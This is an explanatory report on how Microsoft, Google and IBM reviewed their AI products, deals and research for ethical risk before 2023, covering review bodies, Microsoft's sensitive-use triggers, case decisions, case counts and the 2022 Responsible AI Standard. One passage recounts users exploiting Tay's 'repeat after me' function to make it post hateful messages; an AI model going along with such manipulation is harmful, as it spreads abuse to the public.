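# Internal responsible-AI review at large technology companies before 2023

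## What were these review bodies, and why did companies create them?

Between about 2016 and 2022, Microsoft, Google, IBM and several other large technology companies set up committees, offices and rules to examine their own artificial intelligence (AI) for ethical risk. In this work, usually called responsible-AI review, a company examines an AI product, customer deal or research project against its stated AI principles, before or after release. Reviewers could let a project through, advise against it, or limit its features, customers or uses (a conditional release). Some also had the authority to stop a launch or deal outright (blocking power). Outsiders rarely observed reviews, so most of the evidence comes from the companies' own posts and interviews with their executives, with a few academic interview studies as a check.

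A review starts from a statement of principles, but an engineer usually cannot work out from the statement alone whether to ship a particular product. In June 2018 Google published seven objectives for AI, beginning with "be socially beneficial", and four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Six months later Google described the principles as "intentionally high-level" and said that people had to judge how they applied to a case and what to do when two of them conflicted. Microsoft's voice-copying software, for example, can restore the speech of people who have lost it but can also fake a politician's words, as Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told Reuters for a 2021 report, Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control*.

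The European Union's AI Act was still a draft in 2021, and company reviewers were turning down work for reasons that had little to do with whether the law forbade it. In October 2020, a Google Cloud committee voted against building a system to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to. According to Euronews, the members objected that software trained on past data risked repeating past discrimination.

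Security testers look for ways an attacker could break or abuse a system. Responsible-AI reviewers must also ask how the system affects people when it works as designed and customers use it as intended.

The procedure for ethics review, though, borrowed heavily from older product reviews. Harry Shum, then head of Microsoft's AI and research group, promised that an ethics review would "one day very soon" join the privacy, security and accessibility audits that came before each product release (Boyle 2019, *Microsoft will be adding AI ethics to its standard checklist*). Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, found that arrangement in place at the companies with the most settled practices. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. One interviewee called the review "just another thing that teams have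 to go through" before release. Products that legal and policy staff had flagged as high-risk were the most likely to get the full procedure.

### Four kinds of body

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an "ethics board" as any collective body meant to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour. That definition is too broad to show who could decide what, so it helps to separate four kinds.

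An advisory committee studies problems and makes recommendations. The best-known is Microsoft's Aether (AI, ethics and effects in engineering and research), which drew its members from engineering, sales, research and other departments. IT Pro, in *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?*, described it as a non-binding body with no power to make or enforce policy. The page *Aether Committee* on Eric Horvitz's website gives the history from the perspective of the Microsoft research director who chaired the committee. It recounts that Aether took unsettled questions to the company's senior leaders, often with several options and the drawbacks of each. Even without formal power, this access could have given Aether considerable influence if those leaders were willing to listen.

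A case-review panel decides on one product or deal at a time. Google Cloud's panel for customer deals, known internally as "Lemonaid", had about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers. The Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a company-wide panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, ranked above it. IBM's AI Ethics Board, with about 20 department leaders, also reviewed individual cases. Euronews reported that early in the COVID-19 pandemic the board declined a client's request to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings, because manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy. Microsoft's panel reviewed what the company called sensitive uses, those that could seriously injure someone, affect a person's legal position or life opportunities, or threaten human rights.

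A central office has permanent staff, writes the rules and runs the process. Microsoft gives its Office of Responsible AI (ORA) four functions: setting company-wide policy, preparing staff and customers to follow it, managing the review of sensitive cases, and working on public policy. Google's nearest equivalent was its Responsible Innovation team, which made the initial assessment of each case and ran daily operations. An office that defines what counts as a reportable case and makes the first assessment has a large say in what senior people discuss, though its power is less visible than a panel's.

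An external council brings in people who do not work for the company. Google announced one in 2019, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), and closed it nine days later. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can sign a contract that legally binds it to an outside board's decisions, which it cannot easily do with an internal body. The only board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on Facebook and Instagram posts, not AI launches. Internal bodies have better access to information, but management can dissolve them at will.

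In practice, organisations mixed these types. Microsoft's sensitive-uses panel, which reviewed individual cases, spent its first years inside Aether, an advisory committee, before the Office of Responsible AI (ORA) took it over.

### Where reviewers entered a product's life

The earliest stage at which companies reviewed work was research. Google says it changed a project on visual speech recognition, which works out speech from video of a speaker's face, so that the researchers described its benefits as an aid and the model's limits, which made misuse harder. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had an Institutional Review Committee, which Schuett and colleagues credit with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

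While a product is being designed, a central office influences it through rules and required documents, and an advisory committee does so through studies. Aether's experts, for example, examined early versions of GitHub Copilot, a tool that writes computer code, and of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. According to Eric Horvitz's website, the product teams had the resulting guidance months before general release.

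Customer deals need their own review because much of the risk depends on the customer. Reviewers can have reason to refuse a deal even when the product passed its launch review. Crampton gave IT Pro the example of face recognition, where Microsoft supplies the matching software and the customer adds the cameras, database, staff and procedures.

A panel usually decided whether a product could launch. In 2020 Google's ATRC held back new services for reading emotions, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. Microsoft's panel debated the voice-copying software for more than two years before approving its full release in February 2021, on conditions that included verified consent from the person whose voice it copied.

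Committees could also review products already on sale. In 2021 a second Google Cloud committee, "Iced Tea", began reviewing a service that Google had released in 2015 to sort photographs of people by expression.

External councils were badly placed for most of this. Google announced that ATEAC would hold four meetings in 2019 (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). That might have been enough to discuss face recognition in general, but not to follow individual launches.

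Internal reviewers often joined projects late too. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that in the vast majority of cases, product teams seemed to think about responsible AI only at the very end of development. The interviewee had therefore stopped spending much time on deeper remedies, such as collecting new data, and concentrated on fixes that would still work at that stage.

### What prompted the companies to act

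The companies acknowledged to Reuters that around 2016 they were launching chatbots and photo-tagging features with few ethical safeguards and dealing with misuse or biased results in later updates. Three kinds of trouble made this approach harder to defend.

Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users exploited a "repeat after me" function to feed it inflammatory statements, and within days the account was publishing hateful messages. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised on 25 March for "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). According to IT Pro, Microsoft had little internal process for AI until then. About three months after the company withdrew Tay, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an article in *Slate* on how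 people and AI should work together. IT Pro traces the company's later policies to that article. The causal link is the journalist's inference, but it fits the order of events.

Bias in image software was the next problem. In the summer of 2015 the programmer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labelled a picture of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015) quotes a Google engineer, Yonatan Zunger, conceding that much work remained. Measurements later made it less convincing for a company to treat such an error as an isolated bug. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial systems that classify a face as male or female. The systems misclassified darker-skinned women in up to 34.7% of cases and lighter-skinned men in at most 0.8%. MIT News explains that the test set, of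 more than 1,200 images, represented women and dark-skinned people far better than the sets developers normally used, which helps to explain why errors of this size had gone unnoticed. The problem continued after companies set up their first review committees. In September 2021 Michigan Public (2021) reported that Facebook had asked viewers of a video whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates", a misidentification similar to Google's in 2015.

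Project Maven was a different sort of crisis, because nothing had malfunctioned. In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract that let the US Defense Department use its AI tools to analyse drone footage. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the technology could improve the targeting of drone strikes, and that more than 3,100 employees had signed a protest letter by early April 2018. The count later passed 4,000, and at least a dozen people resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (*Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, Fortune, 2018). Google issued its AI Principles six days later, after months of internal debate, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work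 on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018).

The employees had objected to who the customer was and what the software was for. Testing it for bias or for abuse by strangers would not have addressed those objections, which probably explains why the review structure that Google described that December covered "projects, products and deals". Google's principles ruled out weapons, but the same text said the company would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. Management also seems to have concluded that it should limit internal discussion. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said years later that Google afterwards closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Her remarks appear in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan,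 2026), by a reporter with the same surname.

Companies had commercial reasons too. They told Reuters that acting responsibly was in their financial interest, and that clear regulation was essential to customer and public confidence. Some critics call the effort ethics-washing, meaning that the committees exist for show. Google and IBM described turning away clients, which is evidence that the committees did not exist only for show, although executives chose which refusals to describe.

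### Dates, and where the sources disagree

Sources disagree on whether Microsoft's Aether committee began in 2016 or 2017. Eric Horvitz's website says that he and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded it in 2016, but the same page calls 2017 its first year. Crampton gives 2017 in Microsoft's *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, as does a Microsoft company history. The most useful evidence is an analyst's note from the time, CCS Insight's *Microsoft Showcases Its AI Leadership*, which says that Microsoft "will create" an ethics panel called Aether. The note covers the event where Microsoft released Seeing AI, an iPhone app for people with impaired sight, which came out in July 2017. So 2017 is the better date for when the committee began work, though its founders may have conceived it in 2016.

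The better-supported founding date for Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI (ORA) is 2019, which both Crampton and Horvitz give. IT Pro gives 2018, but it also says that Crampton had headed the office since July 2019. *What Does an AI Ethicist Do?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, mentions a full-time post in AI policy and ethics that Microsoft created in 2018, which may be the source of the earlier date. Microsoft's AI principles also date from 2018. Early that year, the company published *The Future Computed*, a book on AI and society with a foreword by Smith and Shum (2018).

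| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2015 | Google apologises for the Photos labels | ANSA |
| March 2016 | Microsoft releases Tay and apologises two days later | Vanian |
| June 2016 | Nadella sets out ten principles for AI development | CCS Insight |
| 2017 | Aether starts work and proposes criteria for sensitive uses | Eric Horvitz's website |
| January 2018 | Microsoft publishes *The Future Computed* | Smith and Shum |
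| February 2018 | MIT publicises the *Gender Shades* results | MIT News |
| April 2018 | Google staff protest against Project Maven | Shane and Wakabayashi |
| 1 June 2018 | Google tells staff it will not renew the Maven contract | Fortune |
| 7 June 2018 | Google issues its AI Principles | Kelleher |
| 2018 | IBM sets up its ethics committee | Euronews |
| December 2018 | Google describes its review structure and reports more than 100 reviews | Google |
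| 26 March to 4 April 2019 | Google announces ATEAC and then ends it | Walker |
| 2019 | Microsoft sets up ORA | Microsoft |
| October 2020 | Google Cloud's committee rejects the lending project | Euronews |
| February 2021 | Microsoft fully releases its voice-copying software, with restrictions | Euronews |
| June 2022 | Microsoft publishes its Responsible AI Standard, the rules its product teams must follow | Microsoft |
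| Summer 2022 | Microsoft starts testing a new OpenAI model for use in web search | Microsoft |

From 2023 on, AI developers adopted a different tool, the frontier safety framework. This is a published policy on how a developer tests its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and what it does when a model reaches a capability threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines a capability threshold as a level of dangerous capability, set in advance, that triggers stronger protections or restrictions.

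## How did Microsoft decide which uses of AI needed special review?

Microsoft chose AI projects for special review based on how they could affect people, not how advanced the technology was. Staff had to report any sensitive use, and the Office of Responsible AI (ORA) then reviewed it separately, in addition to the Responsible AI Standard that product teams had to follow. A simple statistical model that ranked patients for treatment would need this review, but a much more advanced tool for editing holiday photographs probably would not.

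The procedure is fairly easy to reconstruct from Microsoft's blog posts, training material and annual reports, but the outcomes are harder to determine because the company chose which cases to describe.

### The three triggers

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) says employees must report a use of AI if its "reasonably foreseeable use or misuse" meets any one of three conditions. The examples below come from Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025).

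- It might "have a consequential impact on an individual's legal status or life opportunities". Software that decides who gets healthcare first is an example.
- It might "present the risk of significant physical or psychological injury", as a safety alarm in a factory could if it failed to go off.
- It might "restrict, infringe upon, or undermine the ability to realize an individual's human rights". Microsoft's example is a camera system in a public place that could restrict the right to assemble.

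These phrases leave a lot to judgement, but a longer version on Eric Horvitz's website gives more detail. Legal status there includes whether a system treats someone as a minor, a guardian or a person with a disability, as well as marital, immigration and citizenship status. Life opportunities include credit, education, jobs, healthcare, housing, insurance and welfare, and the terms on which people get them. So a lending model that approved everyone but charged some groups more would still count as affecting life opportunities. The rights listed include privacy, freedom of movement and equal protection of the law.

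The word "misuse" considerably broadens what needs review. A publisher who copies an actor's voice for an audiobook, with the actor's consent, harms nobody, but the team that builds the software still has to consider that a fraudster might buy it.

According to the same website, the definition has been "remarkably stable" since an Aether working group first proposed it in 2017. The kinds of harm it covers have been stable, but how likely the harm must be has been less so. On Horvitz's website a use is sensitive if it has a "significant probability" of causing one of the three harms, whereas under ORA's texts it is enough that the use could cause one. *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, Microsoft's online lesson for other organisations, uses older headings: denial of consequential services, risk of harm, and infringement on human rights. The first is narrower than the present trigger,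 since it covers AI that might directly lead to someone being refused a service, while the second is broader in one respect, because it includes emotional harm and almost any scenario involving children.

In May 2023, Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* also mistakenly referred to "a user's legal status" instead of "an individual's". Read literally, that wording would have excluded most of the people the trigger exists to protect. For example, a person who is denied a bank loan is rarely the one using the bank's software.

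Some uses did not need a case review because ORA had already set specific limits on them. Microsoft calls these "restricted uses" and distinguishes them from sensitive uses in its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. ORA updates the restricted uses from time to time. For example, after the European Union's AI Act banned practices such as social scoring, Microsoft added restricted uses to match. A third label, "unsupported", covers foreseeable uses that a team never designed or tested its system for, or that it recommends customers avoid.

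### Who did what

Microsoft describes its structure as a hub with spokes. The hub consisted of ORA, the Aether committee, and RAISE, an engineering group that turned the review requirements into software tools (Microsoft, 2021). The spokes included the Responsible AI Champions, or Champs.

A Champ is a member of an engineering or sales team, nominated by its leaders, who does the work on top of a full-time job. Microsoft launched the programme in 2020. Champs explain the rules to colleagues, help them apply the rules, and identify and escalate sensitive uses. Microsoft says they concentrate on "informing decision-makers, instead of policing", and the job description doesn't give them the power to forbid a project.

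ORA wrote the company-wide rules and managed the cases. Crampton had been Aether's chief counsel before she led the office. The 2024 transparency report dates the start of the Sensitive Uses programme to 2017, but *Governing AI* dates it to 2018. Aether probably wrote the criteria in 2017 and was running reviews by 2018.

Aether advised Microsoft on AI. Microsoft's *Our approach to responsible AI* lists six subjects on which Aether had set up working groups by 2020: sensitive uses, bias and fairness, explaining what AI systems do, reliability and safety, interaction between people and AI, and engineering practice. There is a little outside evidence that Microsoft turned Aether's advice into rules. VentureBeat's *How Microsoft, OpenAI, and OECD are putting AI ethics principles into practice* covers a University of California, Berkeley case study, which found that Aether helped draft Microsoft's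 internal policy on contracts with the US Defense Department.

The Senior Leadership Team, the company's top executives, made the final decisions on the most sensitive and novel cases. By 2023 Microsoft also had a Responsible AI Council, led by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. Its members included representatives of ORA and Aether and the business executives who had to put the rules into practice. A committee of the board oversaw the whole programme.

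Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) reported that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of whom had no other duties. By then, the company had moved members of a separate team, Ethics & Society, into product research and design groups, and had later closed what remained of the team, which affected seven people. Crampton explained that a single team or discipline "was not going to meet our objectives".

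This process depended on someone reporting the case. A salesperson who missed a sensitive use, or chose to ignore it, could keep a deal from the reviewers without anyone in the hub knowing. Microsoft's main answer was compulsory training, which covered the reporting procedure and which more than 145,000 employees took in 2020. Training should prevent honest oversights, but it would do less to stop a team from avoiding review because it had a deadline and expected ORA to object.

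### How a case moved through the system

The online lesson sets out the route that a case took while the review panel still belonged to Aether:

1. An employee who thinks a project meets one of the triggers reports it through a central submission tool, which sends the report to the local Champ.
2. The Champ gathers the facts with ORA and the project team, and follows a guided procedure for assessing the effects on individuals and society.
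3. The Champ searches past cases for guidance on a similar use.
4. If there is none, or the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents it to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group, a panel of specialists from different fields.
5. The panel recommends ways to deal with the risks. It can pass a hard case to the full Aether committee, which advises the Senior Leadership Team, and the executives decide novel cases with large consequences.
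6. The Champ and ORA take the result back to the project team. It may call for technical changes, staff training or a narrower project, or it may be advice not to go ahead.

The third step probably sorted many of the cases. Microsoft said in 2021 that the review included a deliberation when there was "no existing precedent to draw upon", so the Champ and ORA could settle a familiar case themselves. Like case law in the courts, these precedents spared a panel of busy specialists from debating every chatbot from scratch. But if the panel misjudged the first case of a type, later teams would inherit the mistake, and outsiders could not point it out because the file of precedents is internal. Some decisions became what Microsoft calls red lines, which rule out a whole type of use.

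ORA took over the programme in 2019, and by May 2023 the process had changed somewhat. ORA's Sensitive Uses team triaged cases with the project team and its Champ. It worked from the product documentation and the project team's Impact Assessment, which recorded the system's intended uses, the people it affected and its possible harms. The Sensitive Uses team then passed only the novel or particularly high-impact cases to the Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members came from engineering, research, human rights, policy, law and customer-facing work.

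The outcome of a review had also become firmer, at least on paper. In the lesson, the project team receives advice, while in *Governing AI* the Sensitive Uses team "issues its requirements for the project to move forward", and these go beyond the Standard's requirements for every product. I would not read too much into the older wording, though.

According to Horvitz's website, the early process included "potential gating", meaning that the panel could hold a project back. The panel did so in the best-documented case from that period.

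### Face recognition for traffic stops and prisons

A law enforcement agency asked Microsoft for a face recognition system to add to its existing identity checks. It wanted to use the system to check drivers during traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses through the intake tool. The Responsible AI Champ reviewed the risks with the Office of Responsible AI (ORA), the account team and the customer, and they sent all three uses to Aether's panel because each met at least one of the triggers for special review.

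The panel decided each use separately. It would not support the traffic stops, calling that use premature because it believed neither the technology nor the "broader ecosystem" around it was mature enough to limit the harm when the system misidentified someone. Lighting and camera angles vary at the roadside, and a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. Microsoft adds that such systems are more likely to misidentify women and people from minorities, who could then be taken into custody disproportionately often. After Microsoft explained this to the customer, the customer dropped the idea.

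For the two prison uses the panel agreed to a proof of concept, a trial version, with conditions:

- People had to keep appropriate control over the system.
- The customer and Microsoft had to report back to each other on how it worked.
- The customer had to train the staff who used it.
- The customer had to return to Microsoft before using it for anything else.

Microsoft gives reasons for the refusal but only conditions for the approval. It probably approved the prison system because of the setting. A prison can control its cameras and lighting, it already knows who its inmates are, and a guard can check a doubtful match without arresting anybody. In the refused case, the customer asked to check drivers' identities, which can mean comparing one face with one licence. The panel refused a system to identify "persons of interest", which means searching for a face among many and is much more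 error-prone. It is unclear whether the panel would have accepted the identity check on its own. The account also leaves out what prisoners might have thought, although they cannot walk away from the camera and the human rights trigger would seem to apply especially to them.

Microsoft has also described turning down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. It gave similar reasons, again using the word "premature", and dates the resulting red line to 2018. It has not said whether this was the same customer. The California review also led Microsoft to conclude that society needed to debate the technology and lawmakers needed to regulate it.

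Calling a use of AI "premature" when refusing it implies that the answer could change. A refusal based on error rates weakens as those rates fall, while one based on missing laws lasts until legislators pass them.

### Custom Neural Voice

The debate over Custom Neural Voice, the voice-copying software, took much longer, lasting more than two years until the product's full release in February 2021. According to Euronews, Crampton told Reuters that the panel consulted Brad Smith, one of the company's top executives. *Governing AI* mentions several reviews as the product moved towards wider availability, which suggests that some customers were using it before the debate ended.

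Refusing the product outright would have meant losing valuable uses. People about to lose their voice to illness can record it and go on speaking with a synthetic copy, a practice known as voice banking. The software also had commercial value. AT&T used it for a talking Bugs Bunny in a shop, and the insurer Progressive used it for Flo, the character in its advertisements. But unlike the traffic-stop system, the software was dangerous when it worked well, so waiting for better accuracy would have increased the danger.

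The panel chose a conditional release that controlled who could buy the software and whose voice they could copy. Customers had to apply and state their intended use, which had to be on a list Microsoft had already drawn up. A team that included trained Champs approved each purchase. The speaker's consent had to be verified, and technical checks helped ensure that the speaker was actively taking part, so that customers could not use old recordings. Microsoft (2022) calls these controls a "layered control framework".

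Layering the controls made sense because each one had gaps. An applicant could lie about the intended use, and a consent form could be forged, but an impostor would have to get past both checks and then find a cooperative speaker. None of the controls helps much once a finished recording leaves the customer's control. Microsoft says they "helped protect against misuse" but gives no figures on rejected applications or abuse.

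Microsoft turned the conditions from this case into a general policy, Limited Access, for its more sensitive AI services. In June 2022 it announced similar controls for face recognition, restricting it to approved purposes and to partners and to customers who deal directly with a Microsoft account team. By 2024 customers also had to register under the policy to use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. That year reviewers considered voice copying again, in Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Microsoft's chatbot. The concern was that the system might imitate a person unprompted, and the product team added a mechanism to block speech that differs too much from the stock voices.

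### How many cases there were

ORA's Sensitive Uses team processed over 1,900 submissions from 2019 to June 2026, including more than 450 in the final twelve months, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). The average of about 270 a year is far higher than the number in the early years and lower than the number in recent ones. Microsoft published running totals for the period before 2023, so the yearly rates in the table are estimates.

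| Period | Cases | Approximate yearly rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 to January 2021 | over 200 | 130 |
| January 2021 to June 2022 | about 250, by subtraction | 170 |
| July 2022 to May 2023 | almost 150 | 165 |
| Calendar year 2023 | 300 | 300 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | over 450 | 450 |

In the main period this report covers, the reviewers handled perhaps three cases a week, about a third of the recent number. That was even with an increase from March 2020, when Microsoft's teams and customers looked for ways to use AI against COVID-19.

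Microsoft's figures for 2023 are hard to reconcile. The company counted over 600 case reviews by May 2023, and later counted over 900 submissions, 300 of them from 2023. The later count implies about 600 by the end of 2022, and so almost none in the first five months of 2023. Rounding may explain this, or Microsoft may have changed what it counted. For example, one total might include submissions that ORA looked at and sent back, while the other does not. Submissions probably did jump in 2023, given how many generative AI products the company launched that year, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

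The totals also measure how often people reported, which rises with better training and easier forms as well as with riskier products. They do not show how many projects the reviewers refused.

The mix of cases also changed. Generative AI was involved in nearly 70% of cases in 2023 and 77% in 2024. In the year to June 2026, more than 30% concerned AI agents or similar systems that act with some autonomy, and nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers. Sensitive Uses review remained narrower than the separate pre-release review, which covered nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features in the same twelve months.

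Many of the newer cases seem more ordinary than a police camera. Microsoft describes one type, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about workplace benefits. If someone asks how a colleague is performing, the chatbot has no data on that and could make up a plausible answer. The remedies are to tell the chatbot which questions it may answer, base its answers on the right documents and block its access to private data.

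## What did Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard require before release?

The Responsible AI Standard applied to every Microsoft team that built an AI system, including the many teams whose work never went to the sensitive-uses reviewers. Teams had to meet many requirements before release, mostly assessments, tests and documents. Few of the rules gave anyone the authority to stop a product, and the team building a system usually set the targets it had to meet.

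### From the first version to the second

Microsoft issued the first version of the standard internally in autumn 2019 and piloted it with ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. It reported that the teams valued the standard's examples of how problems arise but sometimes struggled with its open-ended wording, and that they wanted concrete requirements, more templates and a closer fit with how they already built software. Microsoft's short summary of the pilot is the main public evidence about the first version.

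More than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote the second version of the standard, according to a reference guide from Microsoft. Many items on a fairness checklist that researchers had developed with AI practitioners became requirements, and the group followed the European Union's draft AI Act while writing. Employees saw a preview in January 2021, and Microsoft published the finished text in June 2022.

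A failure in Microsoft's speech-to-text software helped shape the new version of the Standard. In March 2020 an academic study found that speech-to-text software from several companies made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft's system got 27% of words wrong for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, the best result of the five companies tested, according to Jordan News' *Microsoft plans to eliminate face analysis tools in push for ‘responsible AI’* (2022), a reprint of a New York Times report. Microsoft conceded that its testing before release had not covered enough of the ways people speak. It hired a sociolinguist and collected more data, and it says the Standard's fairness rules record the steps it took. The most important of these rules is to test a system separately for each group, because a gap this large may not show up in an average.

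### How the 2022 version works

The second version of the Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022) is 27 pages long and has 17 goals under six principles. Five goals are under accountability, three each under transparency, fairness, and reliability and safety, two under privacy and security, and one under inclusiveness. Each goal has a code, so A1 is the first accountability goal and A1.2 is its second requirement. Fourteen goals contain a total of 87 numbered requirements. The other three refer teams to the company's existing rules on privacy, security and accessibility.

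Nine goals apply to every AI system, and the rest depend on what the system does. F2, for example, applies only if a system affects who gets resources or opportunities in finance, education, employment, healthcare, housing, insurance or social welfare. T3 covers systems that could pass for a person or produce realistic fake media, and requires the team to make sure people know they are dealing with AI.

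Some requirements concern what happens after release but take work beforehand. RS2.3 requires a team to plan for unforeseen failures and to write down how long it would take to withdraw the whole system or switch off a single feature everywhere. A5 requires the team to identify who will oversee the system in use and to test whether those people can do so in realistic conditions.

In addition to its requirements, the standard makes recommendations, which teams can ignore. These include using Fairlearn, a free toolkit for comparing a model's results across groups. The 2022 text does not require red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, and recommends it only under the goal on stereotyping.

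### The Impact Assessment

A team first had to write an Impact Assessment, typically while still deciding what the product should be. The template from Microsoft (2022) has five sections. The team describes the system and, for each intended use, who will use it, for what task and where. For every use, it also lists the people affected and the likely benefits and harms to each. It then covers limitations, foreseeable failures and misuse, checks the system against the three triggers for a sensitive use, and states what data the system needs. Finally, it lists all the harms in one table and describes how it might reduce them.

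The accompanying guide from Microsoft (2022) describes an imaginary hospital system that predicts how long surgical patients will stay, so that staff can allocate beds. The team building it realises that patients on low incomes may have gone home early in the past for financial reasons. A model trained on those records could predict short stays for such patients even when they are seriously ill, and they could lose a bed as a result. The team considers treating this as a quality-of-service problem under F1, but chooses F2 because the system's purpose is to allocate beds. It then plans to compare results for low-income patients with those for everyone else, and to rework the design if it finds a disparity. An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this harm, since the predictions might match the hospital's records very well.

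*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) offers a little outside evidence on whether filling in such a form changes how people think. It observed that many of the best-known templates were released without any public evaluation. In a single 80-minute class in March 2023, 38 students worked in small teams on Microsoft's template or one of two government templates, for an imaginary video chatbot. Afterwards, half of the students changed their answer about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for the product. Five students newly listed stereotyping among their top concerns, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which asks about it.

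So a form can direct people's attention, though it may also distract them from whatever it leaves out. The students had no launch deadline, and the study measured their opinions, not whether anyone would have built a better product.

Research on practitioners suggests that forms are easier to introduce than the support people need to use them. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. It found that companies increasingly used toolkits, guidelines and documentation, but that practitioners often still lacked the expertise, training and organisational support to do the work well. It calls on regulators to put substantive accountability ahead of procedural compliance. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so some of this criticism comes from inside the company.

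### Who could say no, and when

A1.2 was the closest the Standard came to an approval gate for every system. Before development started, the team had to review the Impact Assessment with its reviewers and "secure all required approvals". The Standard left the choice of reviewers to each organisation's compliance process, and the template set a low minimum: the PM (the product or program manager) should verify that the document was complete. The sign-off box asked reviewers to confirm that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team", which a reviewer could honestly sign while having serious doubts about the product.

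The timing also limits what A1.2 can do, because reviewers approve a plan before anyone has built or tested the system. A1.3 requires the team to update and review the assessment before each new release stage, but doesn't require new approvals. Practice may have been stricter than the public text, because Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from the edition it released, and divisions could add their own checks.

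Once a team has test results, the consequences of missing a target depend on the goal.

| Goal | What the team sets | What it must do if the system falls short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A3, fitness for purpose | Targets for performance and errors | Stop promoting the use and warn customers, close the gap, or discontinue the system |
| A5, human oversight | Criteria for whether people can oversee and control the system | Agree a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap |
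| T1, intelligibility | Criteria for whether people can interpret the output | Agree a plan with the reviewers for managing the gap |
| T3, disclosure | Criteria for whether people know they are dealing with AI | Nothing specified |
| F1, quality of service | Minimum performance for all groups and a maximum difference between them | Rework the design, then document and publish what remains |
| F2, allocation | Maximum difference in the rates at which groups receive something | Rework the design, then document and publish what remains |
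| RS1, reliability and safety | Acceptable error rates and operating conditions | Reassess the intended uses and update the documentation |

The wording for A3 is the closest to a stop rule because it mentions discontinuing the system, but only as one of several options. A team could instead remove the unsupported use from its marketing, tell existing customers about the problem and keep selling the system for other uses.

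Requirements A5.7 and T1.6 are almost identical. Both require the team to work out with its reviewers "how the gap will be managed until it can be closed", and to involve the Office of Responsible AI (ORA) if the use is sensitive. This wording seems to allow a system to go into use before the gap is closed. Neither requirement covers what happens if the team and its reviewers disagree, although RS3.9 sends unresolved issues to ORA.

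RS1.8 can help by narrowing a product's intended use. If a transcription tool fails in noisy rooms, the team can restrict its intended use to quiet offices and tell customers why. But the rule also lets a team respond to a failed test by promising less, and it depends on customers reading the documentation.

RS3.4 gives ORA its clearest authority after testing. It applies when a sensitive use imposes quality requirements beyond those for the system's ordinary uses. The team must then run an evaluation specific to that use, and if the system misses the criteria, ORA reviews the results and will "decide how to proceed". That wording is broad enough to cover either refusal or approval. Teams must also document any changes to the criteria, so Microsoft evidently expected that they might be relaxed.

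F3, the goal on stereotyping and demeaning output, had no release criteria. Teams had to test for these problems and try to reduce them, and Microsoft acknowledged in a note that methods for doing so were less advanced than those for reducing other unfair differences. This left the Standard weakest on a type of harm that became much more prominent with generative AI.

### Teams set their own pass marks

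Microsoft calls the targets Responsible Release Criteria, and the Standard contains no figures for them. Leaving them out is defensible because an error rate that is acceptable in a spellchecker could be lethal in software that helps diagnose patients, and no central office could sensibly choose a figure for every product.

The people who choose the target also want to ship, and they often know roughly how well their model performs. A team that expects a gap of 8 points can set a limit of 10. The Impact Assessment template has no field for release criteria, so the reviewers who approve it before development might never see them. The Standard doesn't require anyone outside the team to approve the targets, except where ORA becomes involved.

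A lax target can also reduce what customers learn. Under F1, a team must publish the performance differences that may exceed its chosen maximum, so a team that sets a higher maximum has less to disclose. F2 avoids this problem because the team must publish any remaining difference, whatever its target.

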